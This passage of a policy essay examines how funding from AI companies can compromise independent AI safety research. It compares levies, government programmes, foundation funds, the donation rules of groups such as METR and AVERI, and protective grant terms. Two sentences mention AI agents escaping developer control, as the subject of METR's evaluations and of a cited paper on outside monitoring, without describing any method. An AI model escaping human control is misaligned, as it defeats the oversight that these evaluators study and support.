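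A law could make the payments compulsory, as Britain did for gambling. The legislature would then set the amount, and a public research body could choose topics and recipients. Matias and Epps's suggestion of 3–5% of research budgets would raise far more than 0.05% of capital spending. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, so 3% would come to $1.3 billion a year from Meta alone. Only part of that budget concerns AI, but even a tenth of the sum would exceed Koivula and Tlaie's highest estimate for one company. A public agency would struggle to spend $1.3 billion a year well at first, because the field has too few experienced researchers and grantmakers.

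Governments can also accept voluntary contributions and run the programme themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon began a programme on fairness in AI, each planning to contribute about $10 million. The agency alone chose the projects, but Amazon had helped decide that the extra money would go to fairness research. The UK's Alignment Project separates the money from the choice of topics slightly better, because OpenAI's contribution became public only after the first round of applications had closed. Both companies were free not to contribute again.

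Foundations have started to fund work on AI without the AI companies. In October 2025, ten US foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve the public. AI companies have no formal part in any of the five decisions, but the foundations do. A researcher who disagrees with the foundations' view of what serves the public may find their funding no easier to get than a company's.

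| Arrangement | Amount | Topics and recipients | Ending the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Companies and foundations | The companies' industry body | Each contributor, for future payments |
| Alignment Project | UK government and other donors | UK government institute | Each contributor, for future payments |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Fixed formula | Independent nonprofit | Each company, by leaving |
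| Compulsory levy | Legislature | Public research body | Legislature |
| Humanity AI | Foundations | Foundations | Foundations |

None of these arrangements guarantees researchers the freedom to publish, which depends on each grant agreement. A levy best protects researchers from retaliation by a company, but it needs a legislature willing to pass it. The Alignment Project's model is easier to set up, and a government could strengthen it by requiring companies to commit their money several years ahead.

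### Groups that refuse company money

Some organisations that study AI companies take no cash from them. The table shows what three of them have published about their policies.

| Group | Cash from AI companies | Gifts from their staff | Free model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No | None from employees of leading AI companies | Yes |
| AVERI | None from leading AI companies | None from their executives | Yes |
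| AI Now Institute | No, nor from any other corporate donor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

METR, which tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, has tightened its rules on donations. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* describes an earlier policy that allowed donations from AI company employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. Under that rule, the staff of a company whose models METR evaluates could have supplied 49% of METR's budget. METR now refuses any donation made by AI company employees or at their direction.

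AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage has also raised the idea of funding audits under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

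The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the economic power of AI companies, has refused corporate donations since it became independent in mid-2022. Its money comes from foundations and generally isn't tied to specific projects. Free model access matters less to AI Now because much of its work is policy analysis.

METR describes the free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) it gets from AI companies as "significant" and uses them for engineering as well as evaluations. Of the five decisions, the companies control how much free access to give and when to end it. METR could buy access to public models instead, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

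Social media research shows how a company can use such access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. The academics could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that boards without competing interests decide who gets access to sensitive data. A similar board could decide which safety researchers may test unreleased AI models.

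METR has negotiated a partial solution. In early 2026 it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report, and METR had more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. This arrangement protects METR's conclusions better than its evidence, since a company could still keep an embarrassing test result out of the report.

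Other groups take company money and rely on rules instead. *Our funding* says that Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also accepts money from companies such as Google. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, accepts donations from AI companies whose models it scores. Its *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* says that all the donors have agreed to its standard testing policy and that their money does not affect scores. A fixed public test makes that easier to believe, because outsiders can check whether a donor's model received special treatment. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether funding influenced a think tank's decision to drop a report.

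### Terms that protect a grantee

A grantee that accepts company money can ask for terms that limit the company's influence. Four of them matter most:

- **Unrestricted money for several years.** A think tank that receives $900,000 up front for three years can publish an unwelcome report in the first year and lose nothing until the fourth. If it gets $300,000 a year instead, it could lose a grant within months. Unrestricted money also lets the think tank change topics without asking.
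- **The right to publish.** The company may need to check a draft for confidential data or for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. The contract can give it 30 days for the first and perhaps 90 for the second, and allow publication if it doesn't reply. It shouldn't let the company ask for any other changes.
- **No ban on criticism.** A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to speak badly of a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put departing employees at risk of losing their vested shares if they refused to sign one. A grant agreement should state that the grantee may criticise the company and may reveal the grant and its terms at any time. Epoch AI lacked that last right when it built FrontierMath for OpenAI.
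- **A cap on each donor's share.** If one company supplies 20% of a $2 million budget, losing it costs $400,000, which a group with decent savings can survive. But a cap on each company would still allow four of them to supply 80% between them. A second cap, on all AI companies together, would close that gap.

A right to publish protects the grantee, but it doesn't protect the public if the grantee would rather stay quiet. HEI's rule is stronger because it requires researchers to report every analysis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) takes a simpler approach by denying all funders control over its mission, programmes and published content. This public promise is useful, but it can't stop staff from guessing what a donor would like.

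Small grantees have little power to negotiate, so it helps if the funder offers good terms to everyone. A community group that applies for one of 200 grants will usually sign whatever terms it is offered. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are already unrestricted. None of these terms prevents industrial selection, though, because the company chooses the grantee before anyone signs.

### What independence costs

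Organizations that refuse company money usually have less to spend. METR needs people who could otherwise work at AI companies, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree because the companies' pay has risen so fast. An independent evaluator may miss a serious flaw if it can't afford experts who understand the newest models.

Independent selection is also slow. HEI expects to issue one call for proposals a year under its new EPA grant. Outside scientists assess the applications, the research committee chooses among them, and the board gives final approval. Each finished study then goes through another review. In March 2025, five years after the early 2020 lockdowns, HEI published a study of how the cleaner air during them affected deaths. Such delays matter more in AI research, because a model may be obsolete within a year. OpenAI, by contrast, closed applications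 for its mental health grants after 18 days. An independent fund could set aside some money for small, fast grants and keep the full process for larger studies.

Other donors have their own aims too. The federal record of HEI's new grant links it to the EPA's goals of American "energy dominance" and protecting car industry jobs, as well as clean air. That may be a formality, and the EPA doesn't choose HEI's studies. But a government that wants to promote its AI industry might be as uncomfortable with some findings as the companies are. Private donors who fear advanced AI have the opposite bias. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that steady money from outside the industry would do more than any other structural change to help outsiders monitor AI systems that escape human control. That is plausible, but if one donor supplied most of the money, the monitors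 would depend on that donor instead of on the industry.

These drawbacks are a good reason not to forbid company money altogether. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of technology companies' influence on research, oppose an absolute firewall between companies and researchers because collaboration can give researchers data they could not otherwise get. Refusing company money makes most sense for groups that audit or grade the companies, since their work is of little use if nobody trusts it. A university team building a better method for testing models can more safely take company money on good terms.

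### When an intermediary depends on the company

AI companies can still influence what gets funded when their money goes through an independent organisation. Suppose four companies each give a nonprofit $2.5 million a year to distribute, and the nonprofit is considering a $200,000 grant to a group that has just embarrassed one of them. If there is a 10% chance that the company will stop giving in response, the expected loss is $250,000 a year, more than the grant. The nonprofit's staff may turn the group down to protect funding for their other grantees, even though no company has asked them to.

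The original source of the money can also be hard to see. Mozilla, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, owns the company that makes Firefox. Most of that company's revenue has long come from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. METR's rule covers where donors work but not what they own, so it refuses a donation from a junior Anthropic engineer but accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has supported strict limits on AI companies, so this particular link seems fairly harmless.

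An intermediary is safer if the companies can't quickly withdraw their money. They could pay five years of funding up front, as an endowment or under a binding contract, or a law could set how much they owe. The nonprofit in the example could then fund the critical group and still have years to find another donor if the company didn't renew.
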